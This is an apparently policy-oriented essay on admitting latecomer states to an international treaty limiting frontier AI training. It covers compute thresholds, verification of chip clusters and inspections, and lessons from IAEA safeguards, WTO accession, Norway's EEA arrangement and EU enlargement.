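Giving latecomers a small allowance during their delay, like the 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person, would not work for training. Suppose the agreement allowed one Nvidia H100 chip for every 10,000 people, free of any other limit. A country of 1.4 billion people could have 140,000 chips. At a typical efficiency of about 40%, those chips would reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about five hours. Even a country of five million people, with 500 chips, could reach it in two months.

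Latecomers could fairly complain that an immediate limit would preserve the lead of countries that had already trained their best models. Negotiators in the ozone talks answered a similar complaint with a delay, money and trade measures. An AI agreement would have to rely more on money and trade. Members could pay for a latecomer's agency and monitoring equipment, and give the latecomer access to existing models and to chips for permitted uses. States that stayed out would get neither the money nor the chips. To avoid paying for data centers built only to gain bargaining power, the fund could exclude those built after a cutoff date, as was done with CFC factories.

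The customs agreement is a good model for the duties that can wait. The latecomer could choose its own dates within a maximum set by the treaty and say which duties it needs help to meet. The members would have to provide that help on time. If they did not, the deadline could move by the length of their delay, but no further without a vote. Because each latecomer would have its own dates, the members would be less likely to face dozens of expired deadlines at once, as happened under TRIPS.

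## Testing whether an applicant can be verified

A government may accept a training limit in good faith and still not know what the chips in its data centers are being used for. Before members admit a state, they need to know whether inspections, reports or technical measurements would reveal a violation there.

### How quickly a cluster could break the limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues measures a training run by its total number of operations, where an operation is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It measures hardware by speed, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

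The draft would require monitoring for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and approval for training runs above 10^22 operations, and it would ban runs above 10^24. Chips count as a cluster if they share a site or have fast enough connections to work together. For further training of existing models, the ban would begin at 10^23.

The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

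Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and that they run at half of their maximum speed. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and adds their rough judgments of how easily governments could find a hidden cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Finding a hidden cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Probably quite difficult |
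| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Difficult below about this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |

Clusters of about 1,000 chips may be the hardest problem. One would cost roughly $30 million at the 2025 prices in the draft. Someone could use it to break the ban in under two weeks, perhaps before anyone found it. Reviewers who visit only an applicant's best-known data centers would miss such a cluster.

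The thresholds will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year. Unless the draft's restrictions on research stopped that trend, members would have to lower the monitoring threshold from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, and to fewer than 2 after two, to keep the same protection. A state with no chips that need monitoring today could therefore have some later without buying more.

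### Which abilities can others lend?

A state needs six abilities before others can trust its compliance:

| Ability | What the draft would require | Could other members supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know which AI chips it hosts | A register of clusters within 120 days, updated every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before chips move | Mostly, from sales records and site visits |
| Make data centers report | Training code, data and the expected number of operations before any run above 10^22 | They could read the reports, but only the state can make them compulsory |
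| License and stop training | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before such a run, and a pause if the agreement's technical body orders one | They could assess the run, but the state must be able to enforce the decision |
| Receive inspectors | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours | No |
| Protect secrets | Logged access to sensitive data, and no copies leaving the site | Partly, with secure equipment and training |
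| Punish violations | Penalties that deter banned research, and protection for whistleblowers | No |

Members can send engineers to a state that has none, but they cannot give it the legal power to stop a company, admit foreign inspectors or prosecute someone. An applicant should therefore pass or fail based on whether it has those powers, not on whether it has enough staff.

Most states would need new laws. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, only the EU and South Korea have both a definition of general-purpose AI and a numerical threshold. Most of the others rely on a written description, from which a regulator can't tell when a training run is large enough to report. Even the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, ten times the level of the draft's ban.

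Reviewers can directly test the regulator's power to stop a run, for example by asking it, without warning, to halt a harmless job and timing the response.

### Checks that work now and checks that need development

The largest sites are easy to spot because of their size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think governments could locate them within days or weeks. Inspectors could then count the chips, seal equipment and install cameras. Such checks are routine for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

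A camera can't show what a chip is computing, but there are other ways to limit or check it. With 2025 algorithms, training required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did, so slow cables between chips would let a site serve users but not train large models. Inspectors could also rerun some of the operator's declared work and compare the results. If these methods aren't good enough for a particular site, the operator can switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is expensive but needs no new technology.

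Remote monitoring isn't ready. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can report on their own use and resist covert tampering by a government. Adding such mechanisms to existing chips might take one or two years if members already know where the chips are. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III* of a series on this technology that existing commercial security designs are unlikely to be good enough, because their makers did not build them to withstand rival states. Governments may also fear hidden backdoors. One solution would be to put two security processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ.

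Checking what people do with a finished model is harder still. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less, because it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much. METR found that AI now does some of the research at Anthropic, so a site that only runs finished models could still help someone get around the limit.

For now, members can verify a state with large data centers only if it lets foreign inspectors work inside them. An applicant should not fail just because nobody has developed a better method, but a promise to install secure chips later is not enough to pass.

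### What inspectors learned from exempting small states

Most states that joined a frontier AI agreement would have few chips, much as most parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have little nuclear material. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Each must also keep a national system of accounting for its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find.

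In 1974 the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol to spare states with very little material most of this work. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the original version suspended all inspections and most reporting. It suspended even the initial report on what material the state had, so the IAEA granted the exemption without being able to check that the state qualified.

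The agency's board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness. It kept the protocol but restored the initial report and the right to inspect. A state must now also give notice when it decides to build a nuclear facility, and the exemption then ends.

States with the old protocol could keep it until they agreed to change. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 13 of the 99 states with a protocol still had the old version twenty years later. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether such states are complying. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA reached conclusions for 175 of 190 states that year, and that the other 15 all had the old protocol. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only in 2024, several years after it started building its first research reactor.

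An AI agreement could avoid such a long wait if its original text let members vote to tighten an exemption for every state that has it. Even a light regime needs someone to answer inquiries. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the states with a small quantities protocol had not identified a responsive contact point, according to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia.

An applicant's account of what it holds may be accurate but incomplete. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the IAEA can vouch that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity only if the state has accepted an additional protocol as well as a safeguards agreement. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access. As of June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no additional protocol in force. An AI agreement should include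 from the start the right to look for undeclared chips, so that members don't have to negotiate it separately with each state.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to have a national authority, an office that collects declarations from industry and deals with inspectors. By 2009 about 96% of parties had one, but fewer than half had laws covering all the key areas, and that share was still around 60% in the early 2020s. Governments evidently find it much easier to name an office than to give it legal powers, so having an AI agency is little evidence that an applicant is ready.

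The convention sensibly limits the burden on small states by tying many duties to what a plant produces. A party must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas with many industrial uses, and inspectors can visit once output passes 200 tonnes. A country without a chemical industry has little to declare, but it still has to pass the law the convention requires.

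### A state with almost no chips

Suppose an applicant's only AI hardware is eight H100s at a university. Those chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. The greater danger is that someone brings in more chips, legally or illegally, without anyone noticing.

This state should declare what it has, name an official who will answer inquiries, and let inspectors visit. Its customs service should report large chip imports so that members can compare them with exporters' sales records. It needs a short law that lets it seize chips and stop a training run. It must also tell the members before anyone installs a cluster above the threshold, and it would then face stricter checks. None of this requires a national AI agency with dozens of engineers.

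### A state that hosts a foreign company's data center

Another applicant hosts 100,000 H100-equivalents that belong to a foreign company. These chips could reach the limit in about three hours, possibly on instructions from engineers on another continent. The state therefore needs permanent on-site inspectors and the power to halt a job within minutes, regardless of what it has promised the company.

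It must also protect the company's code and models, or the company's home government may try to prevent the inspections. If the host lacks the skills to monitor the site, the home government or the agreement's own staff could do the technical work, but the host would still be responsible for what happens there. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes this approach to banned research. If a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three governments are responsible for stopping the research.

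### A state that makes chips or chip tools

A third applicant may have few large data centers, but its exports could equip a secret one elsewhere. If its factories make a million AI chips a year, losing 0.1% of them would be enough for a 1,000-chip cluster. The draft would halt production at any factory whose chips the members could not track. It would control chipmaking machines more strictly than chips, because a machine can supply new chips for years after a state leaves the agreement.

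If the agreement relies on chips that report their own use, inspectors will also have to check that nobody tampered with the chips during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one randomly selected finished device in every thousand in detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered and the test always detected the alteration, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Testing three in every thousand would raise this to about 95%.

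Chipmakers guard their methods, so inspectors may have to do some of their work at the factory gate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stay outside a missile plant and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, the vehicles leaving it. There is also a precedent for inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts them from the IAEA under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

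### Why one standard doesn't work

If the members wrote a single standard for the 100,000-chip data center, the state with eight chips would fail for lack of resident inspectors and a control room it doesn't need. If they wrote it for the state with eight chips, they might ask for little more than a register updated every 90 days, and the large data center could complete more than 700 runs of 10^24 operations between updates.

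The training limit should be the same for every state, but the amount of checking should depend on what a state could do and how quickly. The IAEA already works this way. It estimates how long a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route, and groups the routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. It checks shorter routes and more sensitive material more often and more intensively.

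To make these estimates consistent, experts from thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, helped the agency define a standard model of a secret facility. When the agency applied its revised method to 45 states, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. Members of an AI agreement could define a standard model of a secret data center and estimate how soon each applicant could build and use one.

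### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check that a country has adopted the common standards and can enforce them, while the country's own regulator would deal with companies. Certified countries could refuse to import products made using an uncertified country's AI, or to export AI chips to that country.

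The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) similarly audits how governments oversee aviation safety and publishes the results. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country does not meet ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also assesses whether a country's system achieves eleven outcomes. An AI test could use the same method to find laws that a country has passed but does not enforce.

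Domestic regulators would inspect the companies, so fewer secrets would reach foreigners. That makes certification attractive for shared licensing and testing standards. It is less suitable for a training ban between rivals, because neither the United States nor China is likely to believe the other's regulator when it says nobody is exceeding the limit.

The thresholds would also have to change. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centers with more than about 1,000 chips, and treat 10^24 operations as a trigger for a license instead of a ban. A data center with just under 1,000 H100s could reach that total in about twelve days without needing a data center license. The developer would still need a license, but a developer that meant to cheat would not apply for one.

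### Who should pay and who should inspect

Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, small states could ask the certifying organization to monitor companies for them. They would avoid the cost of setting up an agency, keeping it up to date and protecting its data, though they would still have to impose any penalties themselves. Outside inspectors may also be more convincing than a state's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, pointed out that few people would trust an elevator inspected by the building's owner.

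The members should pay for checks on states with few chips, as they would for accession reviews, because these checks are cheap. Operators of large data centers can pay for their own. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s needs twenty inspectors at $300,000 each per year. That is $6 million a year, or about 0.2% of what the chips cost at 2025 prices. The operator should pay this into a common fund, so that the inspectors do not depend on the company they are checking.

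Neighboring states could also share an inspectorate. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Ten states with almost no chips might need only a handful of inspectors between them. But neighbors may be tempted to overlook one another's violations, so the wider membership should keep the right to send its own teams, as the IAEA does in Argentina and Brazil.

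### When capacity becomes an excuse

Members could use a capacity test as a pretext to refuse a state they dislike, or one whose companies compete with theirs. They would be more tempted to do so if certification also determined who can buy chips or sell AI products. Trager and colleagues expect less advanced states to worry about exclusion, and propose giving them seats on the organization's board.

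Independent specialists should apply the test, as in the accession review, and an applicant should be offered help with anything it fails. If an applicant agrees to let outside inspectors do the work it cannot do itself, members should not be able to reject it for lacking its own inspectors. Rejecting a state with weak institutions and 1,000 chips would leave those chips unmonitored, which is worse for the members than sending inspectors.

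The founders should take the test first and publish the results, apart from sensitive details. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and many of those states have long resented the exemption for the others. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would cover the United States and China, whose many large data centers need the closest monitoring.

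## Giving latecomers a say in the rules

A state that passes every test for admission still becomes a rule-taker, bound by rules that others wrote. Latecomers complain that founders write the rules to suit themselves. In an AI agreement, for example, the founders could train their best models first and then ban everyone from training anything larger.

Founders usually reply that they bore the early burdens, when nobody knew whether others would join, and that the rules would become weaker if they were reopened for each newcomer. The first claim is doubtful for AI, since the leading states would enter the agreement with the most capable models. The second is stronger. If each reopening had a 5% chance of removing an important limit, there would be a 64% chance that the limit was gone after twenty entries.

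How much say latecomers need depends partly on how easily they can avoid the rules. Pauwelyn (2026) argues in *A framework for WTO reform* that participants need more voice when rules become more binding and leave fewer ways out. A training limit with no exemptions would be very binding, so on this view latecomers should have a large say in how it changes.

### What a WTO applicant goes through

The WTO's founding agreement says only that a government may join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". In practice, the negotiation goes roughly like this:

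1. The members accept the application and set up a working party, which any member may join.
2. The applicant describes its trade laws in a memorandum and answers written questions about them, often over many rounds.
3. Individual members negotiate with the applicant over its tariffs and its markets for services. Any concession that one member wins applies to all of them.
4. The applicant changes its laws and agrees with the working party on further commitments.
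5. The members approve the working party's report and a protocol containing the terms.

The bargaining is one-sided. The applicant gets the market access that members already give one another, but has little chance to ask for more in return for its own concessions.

The 38 governments that joined the WTO between 1995 and October 2024 took about ten and a half years on average, and the least developed countries among them took almost thirteen, according to Hassan and Ahmed (2024), in *WTO accession and the Trade Facilitation Agreement*. These averages leave out the 22 governments still negotiating, which had already spent an average of 19.5 years doing so. To join, Saudi Arabia held 365 rounds of talks with individual members and 14 with the working party, submitted about 7,600 pages of documents, and issued more than 70 laws, orders and regulations.

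A government can want strict accession terms because they make it harder for its successors to undo its reforms. Ethiopia began the WTO accession process in 2003 and has reviewed more than 460 legal instruments, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026). The WTO (2026) reported that by that meeting, in November 2026, Ethiopia had signed 11 of the 17 market access agreements it needs, and that members still wanted more legislation. Ethiopia's trade minister nevertheless told them that membership would protect the country's reforms "against policy reversal".

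Strict terms may also bring economic benefits. Allee and Scalera (2012) argue in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* that states gain more from membership when they must change more of their policies to join. That supports requiring real reform from latecomers, but it doesn't justify holding them to stricter rules than the founders follow.

### The extra duties China accepted

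China's terms, published as the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), went well beyond what founding members had accepted:

| Subject | China's terms | Usual rule for members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes on exports | China had to abolish them, except on listed products | Members may tax exports |
| Grace periods | Unless the protocol said otherwise, they ran as if China had joined in 1995 | Founders had the full period from 1995 |
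| Dumping, or selling abroad below the home price | For 15 years, importing countries could disregard Chinese prices unless producers showed that market conditions prevailed | Importing countries normally use the exporter's home prices |
| Surges of imports | For 12 years, members could restrict Chinese goods alone if these caused "material injury" to an industry | Members must show "serious injury" and normally restrict imports from all countries |
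| Reviews | Every year for eight years, then a final one by year ten | Every two to six years at the time |

China did get some time to adjust, including three years to let all enterprises in the country import and export most goods.

In 2012 and 2014, WTO judges ruled that China could not defend its taxes on exports of certain raw materials and rare earths as environmental measures, because the usual exceptions did not cover its promise on export taxes. A founder that had made no such promise could have imposed the same taxes without needing a defense.

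Later applicants faced similar demands. Ukraine, Montenegro and Tajikistan all made commitments on export taxes after China did (Kennard 2017, *The Politics of Expertise*). The number of policy commitments per applicant has also grown, and averages 42. Five newer subjects, including services and intellectual property, accounted for 15% of commitments in the WTO's first five years and 41% in the most recent period that Kennard studied. An extra obligation that members demand from one unusual applicant can therefore become a normal condition of entry.

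### Which applicants get the hardest terms?

*Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc, 2011) argues that existing members' exporters drive the terms. Pelc examined eighteen entrants product by product, using categories about as narrow as caffeinated roasted coffee, and controlled for differences between the countries and for each product's level of protection before entry. The more valuable an applicant's market was to existing members, the more the applicant had to open it.

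Middle-income countries got the strictest terms. Members demanded less of the poorest applicants, while the richest had the most skilled negotiators. Democracies opened their economies more overall than other applicants did but resisted more in key industries. The product data are detailed, but the finding about income depends on only eighteen countries, so one or two unusual cases could have affected it.

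Members can also keep an applicant waiting. Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, describes WTO accession as "essentially power- rather than rule-based". Members whose trade interests are at stake join the working party to delay the applicant or extract concessions from it.

If an AI agreement copied this process, its members would demand the most from the states with the most valuable chips, data centers or markets. Those are also the states whose absence would most weaken a training limit. If each founder could ask for better treatment of its own companies before admitting such a state, bargaining over trade might take years while that state trained frontier models. The treaty should fix the terms of entry in advance and forbid members to add commercial demands.

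### How members learn about applicants

Members use the written questions to find out how an applicant's laws work. Kennard argues that they also join working parties to shape precedents for later applicants. In Kennard's model, one committee accepts or rejects a policy, and a second committee faces the same choice. Some members want to follow the evidence, while others always want to reject the policy. The second committee sees the first one's decision but not its evidence, so it cannot tell whether the first committee rejected the policy because of the facts or because of some members' interests. It may follow a bad precedent even when its own evidence supports the opposite decision.

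To test the argument, Kennard collected 30,062 questions from 33 of the 36 accessions completed by August 2016. Ukraine's accession produced 3,392 of them and Vietnam's 3,385. A computer model sorted the questions and replies into a hundred topics. Kennard then used 11,097 observations to estimate how the topics under discussion affected a member's chance of joining the working party in the next six months.

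Members were more likely to join when the topics resembled those in earlier accessions they had taken part in, and when the topics were new to the WTO as a whole, which is when a precedent would matter most. In the simplest version of the analysis, a member's odds of joining were about 18% lower when the topics differed 10% more from its past work, and about 20% higher when they differed 10% more from all earlier accessions. Both results held after Kennard controlled for trade, political alignment and the size of members' missions in Geneva.

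The two effects nearly cancel out when a subject is equally new to the member and to the WTO, so novelty alone does not seem to attract members. Kennard also finds that trade and politics influence who joins. But many members of working parties never bargain over tariffs. Laos's working party had 66 members, but only nine negotiated tariffs with it. The others could have received any tariff cuts without attending, which suggests they had another reason to be there.

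The first latecomers to an AI agreement will probably set precedents too. If members publish the evidence behind each entry condition, leaving out security details, later applicants can tell whether the condition addressed a real risk or served a founder's interests.

### Norway adopts EU law without a vote

Norway has a different problem, because it has kept receiving new rules since joining the European Economic Area (EEA). The EEA agreement, in force since 1994, gives Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein access to the EU's internal market. In return, they must adopt the EU laws that the agreement covers.

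The three countries and the EU added 624 legal acts to the agreement in 2023 and 557 in 2024, more than two for every working day, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2025). They have added about 14,700 since 1992, of which 8,479 are still in force, according to the Storting, Norway's parliament. A growing share are regulations, which Norway must adopt in full, and a shrinking share are directives, which often leave governments some choice over how to carry them out.

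Norway has the most influence at the start, when its experts can advise the European Commission on a draft law. EU governments and the European Parliament then amend the draft and vote on it without Norway, though Norwegian ministers can still lobby. *Norway in the EU Hallway* (Teige, 2026) describes a meeting in Brussels on 17 November 2026 at which the foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, asked that any EU preference for European industry also cover Norwegian companies.

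Norway can refuse to add a law to the agreement, but the EU may then suspend the related part of it. In 2011 Norway's government said it would reject a directive on postal services. A new government dropped the objection in 2013, so Norway never learned how the EU would respond to a refusal. Once a law applies, a separate body, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, checks that the three countries follow it and can take them to court. It pursued several such cases in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

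Norwegian governments have kept the arrangement mainly because the alternatives are harder. Voters rejected EU membership in 1972 and 1994, and leaving the EEA would put Norway's access to the EU market at risk. The agreement also leaves out the EU's common policies on farming and fishing, which many opponents of membership dislike. A vote in the EU would be worth something, but the majority needed for most laws depends partly on population, and Norway would have only about 1% of the EU's.

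Eide said in 2024 that the EEA agreement "has served Norway well for 30 years", according to Nordic Labour Journal's *EEA report reignites Norway's EU debate*. The committee that reviewed it for the Norwegian government that year called it Norway's most important international agreement, but worried that few people discuss issues that affect many. In November 2026, a majority in parliament rejected a proposal to make it harder to pass EU laws, according to *De banker gjennom EUs lover* (Vermes, 2026). Even the Progress Party, which criticizes the EEA, voted against the proposal.

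Iceland faced the choice again in August 2026, when voters rejected EU membership talks in a referendum. Frogner (2026), in *Islands nei er et sterkt signal til Brussel*, welcomes the result as a signal to the EU.

The arrangement has still caused trouble. A dispute over EU energy laws broke up Norway's governing coalition in January 2025. Fredriksen (2026) argues in *Strever stadig mer* that the EEA is under more strain than Norwegian politicians admit, and warned before Iceland's vote that it might not continue unchanged even if Iceland voted no.

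Norway accepts having no vote because it gets a lot in return and could leave. A state that had given up frontier training would have less reason to be patient if the members kept changing the rules without it.

### Does having no say lead to cheating or rival institutions?

There is little evidence that latecomers comply less because they did not write the rules. Countries that joined the WTO after 1995 had carried out about 87% of their commitments under the customs agreement by 2024, compared with 79% for all members, according to Hassan and Ahmed. But developing countries choose their own deadlines under that agreement. Many latecomers had also just been through years of trade reform, and some of them helped negotiate the agreement after joining. The figures are evidence against the idea that latecomers are generally unreliable, but they don't isolate the effect of having a say in the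 rules.

The EEA figures are no better as a test. In November 2024, 568 acts were waiting to be added to the agreement after they should have taken effect in the EU, up from 542 a year earlier. That is about a year's worth of new law. But the EU and the three countries must agree on each addition, so the backlog may reflect slow procedures more than resistance.

Experiments support the complaint more clearly. In 2010 the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman reported on a game in which players could cooperate or take advantage of one another. A rule that discouraged selfish play increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it by vote than when a computer had imposed it. The experiment accounted for the possibility that groups that vote for such a rule are more cooperative to begin with. But the players were individuals in a laboratory, and governments may respond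 differently.

The objections to the Budapest Convention suggest that excluding states can help a rival institution gain support, even if the exclusion did not create the rival. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a similar case. In 2010 members of the International Monetary Fund agreed to give China and other emerging economies more votes, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. By then, China had proposed the new bank and recruited 57 founding members. China holds more than a quarter of the bank's votes, enough to block major decisions.

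China also wanted to finance construction abroad, so it might have founded the bank anyway. It remained in the Fund, and the new bank often lends alongside the World Bank. China's harsh WTO terms did not lead it to set up a rival trade organization. A state that lacks a say is probably more likely to create a rival if it has the money, but a handful of cases is too few to tell how much more likely.

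A better test of compliance would compare how founders and latecomers carry out the same rule, controlling for wealth and administrative capacity. It could isolate the effect of having a vote only if latecomers gained voting rights at different times, for reasons unrelated to their behavior.

### What each remedy would cost

Drafters have several ways to give latecomers more influence:

| Remedy | Cost in speed | Cost in depth |
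| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled reviews of the rules | Weeks or months of negotiation each time | Low if existing limits continue until members agree on new ones, high if they lapse |
| A vote after a period of compliance | Little at first, more as the number of voters grows | Reluctant states can eventually block stricter rules |
| Council seats for regions | Low, because a small council can meet quickly | Regions may trade their support for weaker rules |
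| Consulting candidates on new rules | A few weeks for each rule | Low, because candidates cannot block anything |
| Protecting core limits from amendment | Severe if members urgently need to change a limit | None if members can still tighten it, high if they cannot |

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to assess its controls at least every four years in light of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. AI rules would need a review at least once a year. Limits that bind everyone should continue if a review ends without agreement, because otherwise any state could end them by refusing to agree.

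Duties that apply only to a latecomer should expire on a fixed date, and the text should say what replaces them. In China's WTO accession protocol, one sentence of the rule on dumping expired after 15 years, but others stayed in force. China concluded that its special treatment had ended in December 2016, but the United States and the EU disagreed. China brought a case against the EU but suspended it in 2019, and it lapsed a year later without a ruling.

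Making a latecomer wait for its vote gives members time to see how it behaves, but AI would change a lot during even a short wait. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, AI time horizons would increase about tenfold during the year of provisional membership suggested earlier. A longer wait would be hard to justify. Independent inspectors should decide whether the latecomer has complied, so that founders can't extend the wait for political reasons.

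Latecomers with voting rights may soon outnumber the founders. With five founders and twenty latecomers, a two-thirds majority is 17 votes, so the latecomers could rewrite any rule without a founder's vote. Founders could require a majority in each group for major changes, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does for rich and developing countries. That protects both groups, but it also lets either one block a stricter rule.

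Regional seats would keep the decision-making body small. The IAEA's 35-member board reserves some seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology and fills 22 others by election, with a share for each region. An AI agreement could reserve seats for the states with the most computing power and update the list every year. A latecomer that became a leading developer would then gain a seat without an amendment to the agreement. Smaller states would have to share the regional seats, and some might be represented by a rival neighbor.

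Candidates should have the right to be consulted from the day they apply, since consulting them takes little effort. China's protocol required China to allow time for comment on most new trade measures before applying them. An AI agreement could similarly require its members to give candidates thirty days to comment on a draft rule and to publish a reply to each objection. In an emergency, members could act first and consult afterwards. Norway's experience suggests that consultation is a poor substitute for a vote if it goes on for decades, but it suits a state that expects a vote within a year or two.

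A rule against loosening the training limit would address the founders' fear that newcomers will weaken it. Latecomers may object that they can't relax the most important rule. Their objection would be stronger if the founders could relax the limit for themselves, for example through a council of only two states. The rule should therefore bind founders too, and it should also stop them from adding duties for latecomers that the founders do not accept themselves.

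## Keeping leverage after admission, and what EU enlargement shows

Once a latecomer has its vote, it has received most of what it reformed to get. The European Union has more experience than most organizations of what can happen next, because it requires a great deal of applicants and has admitted thirteen since 2004. Two of them, Hungary and Poland, later undid some of the reforms that earned them entry, which is known as backsliding.

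### How the EU uses the wait before entry

EU leaders set the basic conditions for joining at a summit in Copenhagen in 1993. A new member needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU, and it must be able to carry out the duties of membership, which include applying all EU law.

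Negotiators divide that law into 35 chapters, on subjects from fisheries to public procurement. For many chapters, the members set benchmarks that a candidate must meet before the chapter can open or close. A benchmark may require a new law, or a record of convictions under an existing one. Every member must agree to each step. Montenegro, which began talks in June 2012 according to the Council of the EU, has therefore had to get every member's agreement dozens of times.

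In 2020 the EU grouped the chapters into clusters and decided that the "fundamentals" cluster would open first and close last. It covers the courts, basic rights, democratic institutions, public administration, procurement and financial control. Reforms in these areas take longest to show results, and governments are most tempted to reverse them. Keeping the cluster open lets the EU delay the rest of the talks if a candidate starts to undermine its judges.

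Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier explained in *Governance by conditionality* (2004) when such pressure works. A government adopts the EU's rules if the reward is worth more than the domestic cost of reform. It must also believe that reform will lead to entry and that the EU will keep it out otherwise. A simplified version of the argument is

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

Here p₁ is the chance of entry if the government reforms, p₀ is the chance if it doesn't, V is the value of membership and C is the cost of reform at home. With invented values of 100 for V and 40 for C, reform that raises the chance of entry from 10% to 90% is worth 80, so the government reforms. If the members would probably admit the state anyway, so that p₀ is 60%, reform is worth only 30. It is also worth 30 if p₀ is still 10% but a hostile neighbor's veto cuts p₁ to 40%. The government doesn't reform in either case,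 in the first because the threat of exclusion is too weak and in the second because the promise of admission is.

Slovakia fits this account. In 1997 the EU left it out of the first group of eastern candidates invited to negotiate, because Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar governed in an authoritarian way. Mečiar did not change course, since fair rules might have cost him power. Voters replaced his government in 1998, the new government reformed quickly, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with its neighbors.

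On the day of entry both chances become 100%, so the left side of the formula falls to zero no matter how much membership is worth. The EU's treaties have no procedure for expelling a member. The newcomer also gains votes, which it can use to protect itself or to bargain.

### How far did the new members slide back?

The early evidence was reassuring. *Why No Backsliding?* (2010), by Philip Levitz and Grigore Pop-Eleches, compared ratings of democracy and governance in the new eastern members with those in post-communist states outside the EU. Reform had slowed after entry, but the new members had not gone backwards as a group. The paper suggested that this was because they depended on EU aid and trade, and because citizens who traveled and worked in western Europe expected more of their governments at home.

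Sedelmeier found in *After conditionality* (2008) that the new members complied with EU law better than nearly all the older ones. Their officials had spent years building offices to adopt that law, and those offices remained after accession.

These studies covered only the first few years. Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 and changed the constitution, the courts and the media laws. The Law and Justice party began to bring Poland's judges under political control after winning the 2015 election. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that combines the judgments of thousands of experts, rates liberal democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 2010 and 2020 its score for Poland fell from about 0.8 to 0.5, and its score for Hungary from about 0.7 to 0.4.

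It is less clear that joining the EU caused this. Serbia and Turkey were still outside the EU, and over the same decade Serbia's score fell from about 0.5 to 0.2 and Turkey's from about 0.4 to 0.1. Most other states that joined in 2004 did not decline nearly as far as Hungary. Expert ratings may also exaggerate the decline. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective indicators, such as how often rulers lose elections, show much less democratic decline worldwide than expert ratings do. Law and Justice lost power after the 2023 election and Orbán lost in April 2026, so elections in Poland and Hungary could still remove a government, even if the contest was unfair.

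Other researchers think membership made matters worse. Anna Meyerrose (2020) found that states belonging to more international organizations committed to democracy were more likely to backslide, and argued that membership strengthens governments at the expense of parliaments and parties. Daniel Kelemen argued the same year that EU money helped Orbán reward supporters, while open borders let unhappy citizens leave. Levitz and Pop-Eleches had expected these same links, aid and migration, to restrain governments.

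Both views could be right at different times, because aid restrains a government that expects to lose it for backsliding but helps one that expects to keep it regardless. On this evidence, joining the EU did not make backsliding inevitable, but it left the EU poorly equipped to respond when a member did backslide.

### Sixteen years of monitoring in Bulgaria and Romania

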